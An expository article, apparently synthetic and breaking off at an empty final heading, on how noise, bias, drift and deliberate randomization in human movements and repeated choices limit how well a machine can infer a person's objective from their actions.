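# Human behavioral variability as a limit on alignment from observed actions

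## What does it mean to align a machine to a person by watching what they do?

In artificial intelligence research, alignment is the problem of getting a machine to serve what a person or group of people actually wants. To help the machine learn what that is, people can tell it, score its work, or explain their corrections. The machine can also observe their ordinary activities, which takes no extra effort from them.

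People who do the same task twice, wanting the same thing both times, rarely do it in quite the same way. A machine that sees only their actions must separate what they want from incidental variation in how they act. Engineers have long studied versions of this task as an *inverse problem*, in which one works backward from observed actions to the objective that produced them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) notes that these methods usually assume people act almost optimally, with some noise, on fixed preferences. Whether the noise puts a hard limit on alignment depends largely on what "limit" means.

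### The setting

A person's *objective* is what they are trying to achieve. It is convenient to write it as a cost function, a quantity the person wants to minimize. The person knows the objective, at least in the sense that they can act on it. The machine, which may be a robot, an interface or a learned model, receives only the person's actions, without the objective or any scores, explanations or ratings.

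Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, turned this asymmetry into an experiment. Participants moved a computer mouse with the instruction to "keep this circle as small as possible". The circle's radius showed the current cost, which depended on both the participant's action and the machine's. The participant could see the circle, but the machine's algorithm used only the two actions. In the simplest version, which 80 people played, each *trial* (one repetition of the task under the same conditions) lasted ten seconds, and the machine kept the average action over the last five seconds. The experimenters chose the cost function themselves, which they count as a key limitation. The participants' goal was therefore known, whereas uncertainty about what people want is most of the problem outside the laboratory.

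*Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026), a later paper from the same group, uses a stricter version of the restriction, in which the helping machine has no access to the cost function, its values, or its gradients (the slopes that show which way the cost falls). The paper's method steers toward the person's optimum without solving the inverse problem.

Related work on *assistance games* gives the machine more information. In these games, a human and an assistant share a goal that only the human knows. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which the assistant observes the human's action but not the preference behind it, and after each round receives the reward the two of them earned. The assistant can therefore try something and find out whether it helped, whereas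 a machine that sees only the human's actions has to assume that they point toward the objective.

### An exoskeleton and a coding assistant

An exoskeleton is a powered brace that adds turning force at a joint while its wearer walks. Laboratories often tune these devices by estimating the wearer's energy use from their breathing. This measurement is slow and noisy, and it may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let 11 people set the timing of a hip exoskeleton by feel, which took about 11 minutes on average. The researchers then shifted each person's preferred timings by up to 8 percent of a stride in either direction, and energy use did not change significantly. Yet preferred timings differed between people by as much as 22.5 percent of a stride. The researchers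 suppose that the wearers were weighing comfort and other things along with effort. Eleven people is a small sample, but the result suggests that breathing measurements alone would have been a poor way to find the timings these people wanted, which their choices at the controls showed directly.

The other case is an assistant that learns from choices. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which guesses a programmer's next edit and displays it. The programmer presses a key to accept the edit or carries on working, and doesn't have to explain a refusal. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the feature handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company trains the model on which suggestions people take and which they pass over.

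Asking people what they want is an alternative to watching them, but they sometimes get it wrong. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people repeatedly choose which of two email scenarios they would rather have AI help draft. Asked afterward what mattered, the participants ranked urgency highest, but urgency had essentially no relation to their choices, which followed the effort of writing the email. A rule that weighted an email's features by what people reported predicted 57.7 percent of choices, and one that weighted them by behavior predicted 61.3 percent. Watching therefore did modestly better than asking, though always guessing the more common answer would have scored 55.2 percent. Some of the remaining errors may reflect inconsistent choices, and others surely come from aspects of an email that the four yes-or-no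 features leave out.

If people acted with perfect consistency, a machine could sometimes learn a lot from just a few of their actions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps players build houses in the video game Minecraft. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the player breaks a single block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other surplus blocks. The same inference would be unreliable if the player often broke blocks by accident.

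### Noise and bias on a dial

Suppose a person uses a dial marked from 0 to 100 to set how much a machine assists them. Their ideal level is 50, but they do not land on it every time because their hand movements and their judgments of what feels right are imprecise. Over many trials, their settings scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about two in three settings fall between 48 and 52. This variation in one person's actions across repetitions is called *trial-to-trial variability*.

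A single setting *a* then has up to three parts:

a = 50 + b + ε

Here ε is *noise*, the part that varies unpredictably from trial to trial and averages zero, and *b* is *bias*, a steady gap between the person's average action and the action that best serves their objective. In the basic example *b* is zero. If the dial's markings misled the person into settling around 53, *b* would be 3.

Movement researchers measure bias and noise separately. In *Accuracy of older adults in judging self-generated elbow torques*, participants produced a reference torque with the elbow and then tried to match it, eight times in each condition. The average of the eight errors is the *constant error*, which corresponds to bias. Their standard deviation is the *variable error*, which corresponds to noise. Someone who overshoots by the same amount on every attempt has a constant error of that amount and no variable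 error. The researchers also checked that the errors did not rise or fall over the eight trials, since a trend would have meant that participants were learning or tiring rather than repeating the same task.

Noise has a convenient property that bias lacks: it averages out. Let σ be the standard deviation of one setting, and let the machine average *n* settings. If the noise on each trial is independent of the noise on the others, the variances add, so the sum of the settings has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical error of the average is the square root of that:

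error = σ/√n

With σ = 2, the machine's estimate of the ideal is off by about 2 after one trial, 1 after four, and 0.2 after a hundred. More trials keep improving the estimate, but ten times the precision takes a hundred times the trials. With the misleading dial, the same averaging converges on 53, which is the wrong number, so more trials make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of averaging to personalize a language model. It treats a user's satisfaction as hidden and each request for a revision as noisy evidence of it. The method records how the model's internal state changes between its initial reply and a revised one, averages those changes over a user's conversations, and applies the average to new questions. Averaging should cancel out the accidents of a single conversation and preserve recurring preferences.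 On new topics, the method improved how well replies matched the preferences of 40 simulated users, as judged by another language model. However, a typed request such as "make it shorter" provides more information about a preference than an action alone.

The σ/√n rule depends on conditions that real people may not meet, including independence between trials. *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* treats the point a person aims at as unobservable and estimates it by averaging where their movements end, assuming that the aim stays constant within a block of trials. It also cites earlier evidence that people correct their aim from one movement to the next. If they do, successive trials are not independent, and σ/√n no longer gives the right error.

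The σ/√n rule also requires the ideal to stay fixed. In a real version of the dial, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, asked 24 people wearing ankle exoskeletons to find their preferred assistance repeatedly while walking. The participants used a blank touch-screen grid without knowing which settings they were changing, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022). Preferences ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-meters of torque, and the standard deviation of one person's repeated choices averaged 1.7, which is fairly consistent given how widely people differed. If the rule held, four trials would reduce the error to 0.85 newton-meters and a hundred would reduce it to 0.17. But people took about 105 seconds to settle on a preference, so a hundred trials would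 mean nearly three hours of walking. Participants new to exoskeletons also came to prefer more torque as the experiment went on, so their hundredth setting would not measure the same ideal as their first.

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) go further in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, arguing that preferences emerge through the interaction itself, so a static picture of them is the wrong starting point. On that view, the fixed 50 is a convenience. It is still useful because it isolates the effect of variability from that of a changing objective.

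### Three quantities that "limit" can refer to

*Estimation error* is the gap between the machine's estimate of the ideal and the ideal itself. If the noise on the dial is independent and unbiased, this error is σ/√n, which goes to zero as the number of trials grows.

*Prediction error* is the gap between the setting the machine predicts and the setting the person chooses next. It comes from error in the machine's estimate of the ideal, which has variance σ²/n, and from random variation in the person's next choice, which has variance σ². The total variance is σ²/n + σ², and more trials shrink only the first term. If the ideal were 50 and the machine's estimate were exactly right, its predictions would still miss by about 2.

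*Execution cost* is what the person loses through their own variability, even when the machine knows the objective exactly. Let the cost of a setting *a* be ½(a − 50)², so a setting of 50 has a cost of 0 and a setting of 48 or 52 has a cost of 2. The average of (a − 50)² over many trials is the variance, σ² = 4, so the average cost is ½ × 4 = 2. This average does not depend on how many trials the machine has observed.

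| Trials observed | Estimation error | Prediction error | Execution cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.24 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.01 | 2 |
| No end of trials | 0 | 2 | 2 |

(The two errors are in dial units and the cost is in units of the cost function, so it is an accident of σ = 2 that both columns end in the same number.)

Designers already allow for prediction error. Jackson and his co-workers at Cursor remark that sometimes even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning would not know what the user will do next, and that the right response is then to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of their training scheme, the model's reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for making none. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent.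 The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The programmers had not become more predictable, but the model had become better at recognizing when it could not predict them.

Execution cost is familiar from experiments on movement. According to *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, that research starts from the observation that practice and care can reduce the error in a movement but never remove it. The paper describes an early experiment in which people reached quickly for a touch screen, where hitting a green circle earned a reward and hitting an overlapping red circle brought a penalty. The best place to aim depends on how much a person's touches scatter. Someone with an unsteady hand should aim further from the red, and will still sometimes hit it. On the dial, where errors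 in either direction are equally bad, the best aim is 50, and the remaining execution cost of 2 comes from unsteadiness.

The person incurs that cost only while they set the dial themselves. If the machine sets the level to its own estimate after n trials, the average cost is ½σ²/n, which is 2 after one trial, 0.5 after four and 0.02 after a hundred. An exoskeleton can take over the choice of torque in this way, but it cannot take over the walking, so any variability that remains in the wearer's steps will still add to their cost.

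A limit on what the machine may observe is separate from the limit set by variability in a person's behavior. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) derives a ceiling on personal AI from the system's history of observations, which the user can extend or cut back by granting and revoking access to data. If a person shared very little, this ceiling would be low even if their behavior were perfectly consistent.

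*Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, a poster by Isa (2026), gives two guarantees for a machine that helps someone else minimize a hidden cost. When the other party responds without randomness, the bound on the gap between the cost reached and the lowest possible cost shrinks toward zero. When the other party is noisy, the bound gains a constant term, a *noise floor*, that repetition does not remove. Because this is an upper bound, it does not show that variability prevents every method from doing better than the floor. The floor also rises when the machine responds more strongly to what it observes, so it depends partly on the machine's design.

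A *hard* limit should be one that neither more observation nor a better method can lower. In the dial example, where the ideal setting is fixed and the noise is independent and unbiased, variability sets a hard limit on predicting the person's next action from past settings and on how well they do while they turn the dial themselves, but not on knowing what they want. Real people are biased, their trials depend on one another and their objectives change, so it remains to ask in which of these three senses their variability is a hard limit, and under what conditions.

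## Why does the same person move differently each time?

In the dial example, one number, σ, described all of a person's scatter, and each trial was an independent draw. In real movements, errors enter at several points between seeing a target and touching it, and some persist across trials while others disappear by the next one. A machine that averages over many actions will remove the brief errors much more easily than the persistent ones.

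Not all of the scatter is noise, either. Some of it can come from learning, or from a person trying something out.

### From seeing a target to touching it

Someone reaching for a cup has to locate the cup and their own hand, turn those locations into a motor command, and turn the command into muscle force. Phataraphruk, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Posture dependent factors influence movement variability when reaching to nearby virtual objects*, distinguish the noise that arises at each stage. *Sensory noise* is error in locating the hand or the target, *planning noise* arises as the brain converts the locations into commands, and *execution noise* as the body converts the commands into movement.

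An observer sees only the combined result of these stages, so experimenters change the conditions to separate them. Phataraphruk and colleagues had ten people reach for remembered targets about 12 centimeters away, sometimes with a marker showing their fingertip and sometimes without it. Their endpoints scattered more widely without the marker. For one representative participant, the scatter with the marker visible stretched roughly along the line of sight, which suggests trouble in judging depth. The participants also began some reaches with the arm rotated outward and others with it rotated inward, keeping the hand in the same place. This rotation changes what the muscles must do but not the path the hand must take, so the resulting change in the pattern of scatter suggests that execution contributes to the variability.

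The mix of causes depends on the task. *A Sensory Source for Motor Variation* attributes nearly 92 percent of the variance in primates' smooth pursuit, the eye movement that follows a moving object, to errors in sensing how the object moves. *The sources of variability in saccadic eye movements* (van Beers, 2007) concluded that sensing, planning and execution all contribute to variability in the rapid jumps the eyes make between fixed points.

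Planning can also go wrong in the same way every time, which corresponds to bias in the dial example. Van Beers (2009) distinguishes noise in planning from a systematic error in converting a target's location into a command, and gives the example of people who regularly miss when they cannot see their hand.

### Why faster movements are less accurate

The firing of motor neurons, which drive the muscles, becomes more variable as it becomes stronger. Its standard deviation is roughly 10 to 25 percent of its average, so a command twice as strong carries about twice as much noise. Faster movements need stronger commands, so this *signal-dependent noise* makes them less accurate and gives people a reason to move more slowly.

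A simplified model shows why. Treat the hand as a mass that has to travel a distance A in a time T, with new, independent noise in the force at every instant. The force required is proportional to A/T², so halving the time takes four times the force. If the noise had a fixed size, moving faster would improve accuracy, because the errors would have less time to build up:

fixed noise: scatter at the end ∝ T^1.5

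Halving the time would then cut the scatter to about 35 percent of what it was. With signal-dependent noise, however, the noise grows along with the force:

signal-dependent noise: scatter at the end ∝ (A/T²) × T^1.5 = A/√T

Halving the time now makes the noise four times as large, so the scatter rises by about 40 percent (4 × 0.35 ≈ 1.4). A person who needs to hit a small target therefore has to slow down. The same assumption helps explain why natural reaches are smooth, since abrupt changes in speed need strong commands, which are noisy.

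People do slow down for small targets, in a regular way that psychologists call Fitts's law:

duration = a + b log₂(2A/W)

Here W is the width of the target, and *a* and *b* are constants that differ between people. Each halving of the width adds the same amount, *b*, to the duration. Signal-dependent noise is the usual explanation, but Al Borno, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling...*, reproduced the law without motor noise. They simulated an arm with 47 muscles and used a partly random search to find commands that moved the hand to a target 15 centimeters away. As the target shrank from 16 centimeters across to 1.4, the durations followed Fitts's law closely (R² = 0.974). Their explanation is that a small target rules out many of the fast solutions, so the search is more likely to find a slow one.

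A good fit to Fitts's law doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because models with signal-dependent noise also fit it, as did a simpler version of the simulation without muscles. How much people's durations vary is more telling, because the full muscle model matched that pattern too and the simpler version did not. Al Borno and colleagues argue that signal-dependent noise need not be the only cause of the law. They do not deny that it exists or that it may contribute.

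### Before the movement or during it?

Researchers have disagreed about how much variability is already present when a movement starts. In *The role of execution noise in movement variability* (2004), van Beers and colleagues examined the directions in which the endpoints of reaches spread out. Planning noise could not explain the pattern, but noise in the strength and duration of the motor commands explained it well. They concluded that this execution noise accounts for at least a large proportion of movement variability in general.

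In *A central source of movement variability* (2006), Churchland and colleagues recorded single neurons during a highly practiced reaching task, in the period before each reach began. Small variations in this preparatory activity were related to how the reach turned out, which would not be expected if all the noise entered during execution. According to *Fluctuations in Human Corticospinal Activity Prior to Grasp*, such activity may explain about 50 percent of the trial-to-trial variability in monkeys' reach speed.

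The same paper measured how excitable the pathway from brain to muscle was as people prepared to grasp an object. People differed in how variable their timing was, and the rise in the variability of this excitability explained at least about 40 percent of those differences. This is consistent with planning contributing to variability, but the figure describes differences between people, not the share of any one person's variability that comes from planning.

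The order of the errors also helps separate planning errors from execution errors. Suppose a reach lands a centimeter too far to the right. If the plan was good and the muscles caused the error, a person who corrects for the miss will aim a little to the left next time, so successive errors will tend to fall on opposite sides. If the plan itself had shifted to the right, part of the shift will carry over, and successive errors will tend to fall on the same side. Eggert, Henriques and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling inter-trial variability of pointing movements during visuomotor adaptation*, describe an earlier pointing study by van Beers in which the correlation between successive errors was close to zero. Execution noise alone would have made it negative, so the most likely explanation is a mixture of execution noise and shifts in the plan.

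Later recordings indicate that planning also contributes to this variability. Even-Chen, Sheffer and colleagues (2019), in *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex*, found that when a monkey's preparatory activity deviated from its average for a target, the early part of the reach tended to deviate in a corresponding direction. Al Borno and colleagues also analyzed recordings from a monkey, whose reaches averaged 461 milliseconds to a 2-centimeter target and 661 milliseconds to a 0.75-centimeter one. Preparatory activity explained more of the variation in duration when the target was small, which they had predicted because they expected a demanding task to be more sensitive to the exact plan.

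### Slow drift

*Motor Variability Arises from a Slow Random Walk in Neural State* (Chaisanguanthum, Shen and Sabes, 2014) suggests how both sides could be partly right. The researchers trained two monkeys to reach for targets, rewarding them for accuracy, then recorded around 60 neurons at a time while the animals made about 300 reaches to each target in a session. Even after this practice, the standard deviation of reach speed to the same target was 12 percent of the average.

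The average speed and direction of the reaches drifted slowly over the session. This drift accounted for 41 percent of the variance in speed in one monkey and 24 percent in the other. For direction, it accounted for 18 and 24 percent. The rest of the variance was fluctuation from one reach to the next.

Preparatory activity predicted 24 percent of the variance in speed in one animal and 12 percent in the other, well below the earlier figure of about half. When the researchers removed the drift from both the neural activity and the movements, the neurons predicted almost none of the remaining variation. They concluded that the drift is central, while the fast fluctuations arise elsewhere, probably closer to the muscles. In sessions where the neurons drifted more, the reaches also tended to drift more. Drift may also have affected the result from Even-Chen and colleagues, who adjusted their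 recordings for differences between days, which would not remove drift within a day.

Professional athletes' movements also drift. Chaisanguanthum and colleagues examined 160 cases from the 2011 baseball season in which a pitcher threw at least 70 fastballs of one type in a game. The point where the ball left the hand varied with a standard deviation of 4.4 centimeters, and drift accounted for 9.5 percent of that variance. Faulty cameras are an unlikely cause, because opposing pitchers in the same game did not drift in the same direction. The researchers suggest that the drift comes from learning, because people keep adjusting to their own errors and the adjustments are noisy.

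The monkeys' drift did not run steadily in one direction, as it would if growing tiredness were the cause. *Reinforcement regulates timing variability in thalamus* reports similar slow fluctuations in humans and monkeys who had to produce time intervals of a set length. These fluctuations lasted for minutes and dozens of trials, and they were specific to the context, so a general change in alertness could not be the only cause.

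Drift weakens the case for simply collecting more trials. Suppose that 30 percent of the variance on the dial, or 1.2 out of 4, is drift, and that the machine takes its readings in a burst so short that the drift barely changes. The fast part averages out but the drift doesn't:

error = √(1.2 + 2.8/n)

After a hundred trials the error is about 1.1, compared with the 0.2 predicted by the σ/√n rule. If the drift fluctuates around the true ideal, the machine can still average it out by spreading its readings over a longer period. The timing of the readings therefore matters as well as their number.

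### People correct the errors that matter

Suppose a person has to press on two sensors, one with each index finger, so that the forces add up to 10 newtons. Pressing with 5 and 5 will do, and so will 6 and 4. Let each finger's force have a standard deviation of σ = 1 newton across trials, and let ρ be the correlation between the two fingers. The variance of the total is then

2σ²(1 + ρ)

If the fingers vary independently, ρ is zero and the total force has a standard deviation of 1.41 newtons. If one finger eases off when the other presses harder, so that ρ is −0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.45 newtons. Each finger varies as much as before, but the person controls the total force about three times as precisely.

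Sternad, Abe and colleagues (2011), in *Neuromotor Noise, Error Tolerance and Velocity-Dependent Costs in Skilled Performance*, note that studies of finger forces support this pattern, with more variation that leaves the total force unchanged than variation that changes it. The theory of *optimal feedback control* offers an explanation. It models a person as continually correcting a movement to minimize a combination of error and effort. Corrections take effort and add noise, so the person has no reason to correct a deviation that does not affect the goal. Kille, Hagemann and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience*, call variation that affects the goal *task-relevant* and variation that does not *task-irrelevant*. When someone reaches for a point, drifting sideways halfway along is mostly task-irrelevant, but ending off to the side is task-relevant.

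People also account for their own noise when choosing what to attempt. Sternad and colleagues had 18 people play a virtual version of skittles, swinging a tethered ball around a post to hit a target. Many combinations of release angle and speed would hit the target, but some left more room for small errors. Players settled on these combinations, even in a layout where they were close to throws that would hit the post and bring a large penalty. In another layout, players threw at a range of speeds, and the faster throws were no more variable than the slower ones, although a simple reading of signal-dependent noise predicts that they would be. The researchers think the geometry of the task probably channeled the variation into directions where it did no harm.

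A person's σ therefore depends on which part of the action a machine looks at and on what the person is trying to do, so the machine can't measure it once and apply it everywhere. In the pressing task, a machine that watched one finger might infer that the person had no clear goal, when the total would have shown a fairly exact one. The shape of the variation may thus be a clue to the objective.

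### Is some of the variability exploration?

Variation may also help people learn by letting them see what happens when they do something slightly different. The best-known evidence comes from Wu and colleagues (2014), who found that people learn more efficiently when the structure of their natural variability matches what they have to learn, according to *Reinforcement regulates timing variability in thalamus*. Phataraphruk and colleagues describe another result from the same work, that a person's initial variability can predict how quickly they will learn. People's reaches also become more variable during periods of low success.

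Van der Vliet (2017) points out in *Movement state noise and output noise relate to visuomotor adaptation rate* that other studies have not consistently found that more variable people learn faster. He suggests that noise may consist of distinct processes with different effects on learning. This is plausible. Correcting errors strongly helps if they come from drift in a person's plans, because those errors are informative, but if they come from the muscles, a strong correction mostly responds to chance. Two people who look equally variable could then learn at quite different rates, and a study that measured only their total variability would miss the reason. Reducing variability is also one of the main effects of practice, so a learner's variability may simply be what they have not yet trained away.

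The clearest way to identify exploration is to measure motor noise separately. In *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise*, Chen, Mohr and Galea (2017) asked 24 people to trace visible lines, to measure how accurately each could make a movement they had already chosen. The same people then had 25 attempts to match each of several hidden paths, guided only by a score. Their movements varied a lot at first, but by the end of each search the variation had fallen most of the way to its level in the tracing task. They also made bigger changes after low scores than after high ones. Much of the early variation was therefore a search for a better movement.

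Eggert and colleagues found something similar when people adapted to a display that misrepresented which way they were pointing. Variability rose early in training, and a model with extra planning noise fitted the data better than one with extra execution noise. Exploration would produce that pattern, but an unsettled plan might too.

The evidence that people vary their actions to explore is thus much stronger when they are searching for something than when they already know what to do. Someone new to the dial might turn it to 70 to feel the difference, and a machine that included that setting in its average would treat an experiment as a preference. The variation that remains in an experienced user's settings is less likely to be deliberate.

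### When a machine suppresses the variation

Many assistive robots treat all variation in movement as error. Kille and colleagues tested how this affects users. Their 41 participants held the end of a robot arm and moved it between four targets as quickly and accurately as they could. In one condition, the robot gave no assistance. In another, it pushed toward the target and resisted speed with constant strength, which suppressed variation throughout the movement. In the final one, it helped gently at first and more firmly over the last third of the distance, which left people freer to vary along the way.

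| | No assistance | Variation suppressed | Variation preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak sideways variance (cm²) | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Variance at the target (cm²) | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Time to settle on the target (seconds) | 2.64 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Usability (out of 7) | 3.80 | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 3.69 | 4.92 | 5.80 |
| Sense of agency (out of 7) | 4.82 | 5.35 | 5.46 |

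Both kinds of assistance made people faster and more accurate, and the small differences in performance between the two were not statistically significant. Suppressing the extra variation brought no measurable benefit, and people found the robot harder to use. But they did not feel significantly less in control of their actions, less absorbed in the task, or less confident in their ability to do it.

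Kille and colleagues take this as evidence that the structure of variability itself affects how people experience a machine. But at the start of a movement, the suppressing robot also resisted the person's speed 7.5 times as strongly as the other robot did. People may have disliked pushing against that resistance, regardless of its effect on their variability.

The table is also relevant to execution cost, the loss from people's own unsteadiness. Both kinds of assistance cut the variance at the target by about 80 percent or more. Part of the reason may be signal-dependent noise, since a person who can push less hard adds less noise. However, the experimenters had programmed the robot with the location of each target, so it did not have to infer from the person's movements where they wanted to go.

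## Why does the same person choose differently when asked again?

When someone reaches for a cup, some of the variation comes from their muscles. Choosing between two gambles with the odds printed on a screen takes only a key press, and the numbers are easy to read, yet people still answer the same question differently, sometimes within minutes. A machine that learns from these choices has the same problem as one that reads settings off the dial, except that errors can't be small when there are only two options, because any error means picking the other one.

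### How often people reverse themselves

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee (1951) spent about four months offering bets to nine Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen. Each person could accept or refuse a bet on beating a particular hand of poker dice, with set winnings and losses. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Noise in Cognition* that people's answers were inconsistent, and more so when accepting and refusing had similar expected values (the average payout over many plays).

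In later experiments, according to the same review, people reversed themselves on about 25 percent of repeated choices between gambles with similar expected values. Some of those reversals reflect a gradual move toward safer gambles, but more than 14 percent of repeated answers were still inconsistent after researchers allowed for that trend. When one gamble was clearly better, with more chance of the large prize and no more chance of getting nothing, people reversed themselves only about 2 to 5 percent of the time. If slips of the finger caused most reversals, they would be about as common on these easy questions as on hard ones.

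Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, repeated the same gambles many times and compare their results with two earlier studies:

| Experiment | Repetition | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Hey (2001) | Five rounds, comparing neighboring rounds only | 10.2% |
| Glöckner and Pachur (2012) | Each choice repeated once | 21% |
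| Spicer and colleagues, first experiment (155 people) | Four rounds in one session | 19.3% |
| Spicer and colleagues, second experiment (28 people) | Twelve rounds over three days | 24.0% |

A reversal rate is higher than the rate at which people depart from their usual answer, because either answer in a pair can be the odd one out. If a person picks their favored option with probability *p*, independently each time, two answers differ with probability

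2p(1 − p)

A reversal rate of 24 percent gives a *p* of about 0.86, so the person goes against their usual answer about one time in seven. This is an average over questions, and probably combines some that people almost always answer the same way with others that they answer almost at random.

Spicer and colleagues suspected that the surrounding questions might change people's choices, since a prize of £5 looks better after a run of small prizes. They repeated some rounds in the same order and others in a different order, but the order made no difference to how consistently people chose. People were less consistent when the repeated rounds were further apart, which resembles the slow drift in reaching movements.

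### Practice and consistency

People also became more consistent as they repeated the choices. In the first experiment, they chose the gamble with the higher expected value slightly less often as the rounds went on, and increasingly picked whichever gamble had the smaller chance of the worst outcome. Spicer and colleagues also fitted a separate formula to each person for how much they valued larger prizes, and found no reliable change in how well people's choices followed it. These results don't show that people came closer to choosing what they want as they became more consistent.

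Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, found that people's choices became more consistent with repetition. They asked 308 people to choose from 15 sets of gambles five times each, without feedback. By the last round, a single ranking of the gambles could explain the choices of 57.5 percent of people, nearly twice the share in the first round. The share whose choices also fitted expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, rose similarly, to 40 percent.

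The two results are compatible. Someone who always takes the safer gamble has a coherent ranking, even if they give up some money on average. But a machine can't infer from growing consistency alone whether a person has worked out what they want or has settled on a rule that saves effort. In the second case, their choices would become less noisy but might become biased.

### Errors in combining information

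One explanation for reversals is that the mental work of reaching a decision is imprecise. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, using a task with right answers. People saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns, at about three a second, and judged which of two or three "decks" the patterns came from. Each pattern was weak evidence, so the best method was to add up the evidence from all of them.

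An error in choosing the final response occurs once, however long the sequence is, but an error in interpreting or adding up the evidence can occur with every pattern. After *n* patterns, the variance is therefore

n × (variance added per pattern) + (variance added by the final response)

People's variability rose almost linearly with *n*, so the final response could not be the main cause. Errors in seeing the patterns would also build up with *n*, but they could explain the results only if people's threshold for telling angles apart were around 20 degrees. A separate test put it at 2.4 degrees. Drugowitsch and colleagues concluded that imperfect inference caused most of the avoidable errors. They also showed people identical sequences more than once, which helps separate errors that recur from errors that don't. About two-thirds of the loss came from imprecision (noise on the dial) and the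 rest from systematic departures from the best method (bias).

Other perceptual tasks show a similar shortfall. In *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, Stengård and van den Berg (2019) had 30 people search for a tilted ellipse among others. The participants' performance averaged 18.1 percent below the best possible. The researchers found no sign that the shortfall depended on whether the display flashed up for 67 milliseconds or stayed until the person answered. In a later task, described by Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, people were right 77 percent of the time. Even with the same visual errors, the best method would have been right 87 percent of the time.

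Asking people how sure they are may not reveal these errors. Herce Castañón and colleagues had people judge the average tilt of a group of patterns. People adjusted well to the difficulty when the patterns were faint, but when the patterns were clear and harder to average because they varied a lot, people were too confident and failed to opt out of difficult trials.

Choosing between gambles has no right answer in this sense, so the finding may not carry over to preferences. The best evidence that it does comes from brain imaging. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019), 33 people each made 108 choices among gambles while their brains were scanned. Nobody was fully consistent, but the median person broke the rules of consistent choice only 59 times, compared with about 4,570 for simulated people choosing at random. Several brain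 regions were more active when a choice was more inconsistent, and the same regions also tracked how much the person valued what they chose. An area that handles early vision showed no such link to inconsistency. This fits the idea that the valuation itself fluctuates, but one of those regions also responds to difficult choices. Because people are least consistent on difficult choices, its activity may reflect difficulty instead.

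### Giving different answers on purpose

People might also vary their answers because they want to. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between pairs of gambles. In a typical hard question, one gamble had a 75% chance of paying 38 tokens and a 25% chance of paying 77, and the other paid 16 or 94 with equal probability. In the first part, each question came up three times in the same form, far apart and without warning. In a later part, the researchers told the students they would see each question three times in a row.

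In the first part 90 percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and in the later part 71 percent did. Nearly all the changes were on hard questions, where neither gamble was clearly better. The 90 and 71 percent figures count everyone who varied at least once, so they are not comparable with the reversal rates above. Comparable rates can be calculated from the share of students who gave mixed answers to a hard question, which averaged 46 percent in the first part and 41 percent in the later part. When someone's three answers are mixed, two of the three possible pairs differ, so the reversal rates are about 31 and 27 percent. Telling people about the repetition therefore made little difference.

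People seem unlikely to forget or miscalculate between two identical questions asked in a row. Most students who changed their answers said afterward that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. In some rounds, the students could pay one token to have a coin flip determine their choice, and 29 percent did so at least once. Half of a separate group varied their answers to one question even when the stakes were ten times higher.

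Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomization is the main cause of the variation in both parts. They acknowledge that this conclusion assumes a person's tastes do not fluctuate between one question and the next. The inference from the later part to the first is also weak, because a student who varied on a hard question when forewarned was only 14 percentage points more likely to have varied on the same question earlier.

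Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment with 49 people and recorded the path of the mouse as they chose. A path that curves toward the other option suggests that the person felt torn. The proportions who varied were similar, at 84 and 65 percent. When the repetitions came in a row, the paths curved on the first choice and were much straighter afterward, as if people were carrying out a plan. When the repetitions were far apart, the paths curved as much on the last choice as on the first. On hard questions, people who varied in one part were no longer more likely to vary in the other, though a sample of 49 could easily miss a weak link. The evidence for deliberate mixing is therefore good when people know a question will be repeated, but weaker for ordinary reversals, the kind a machine would usually observe.

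### Offering people their own mixtures

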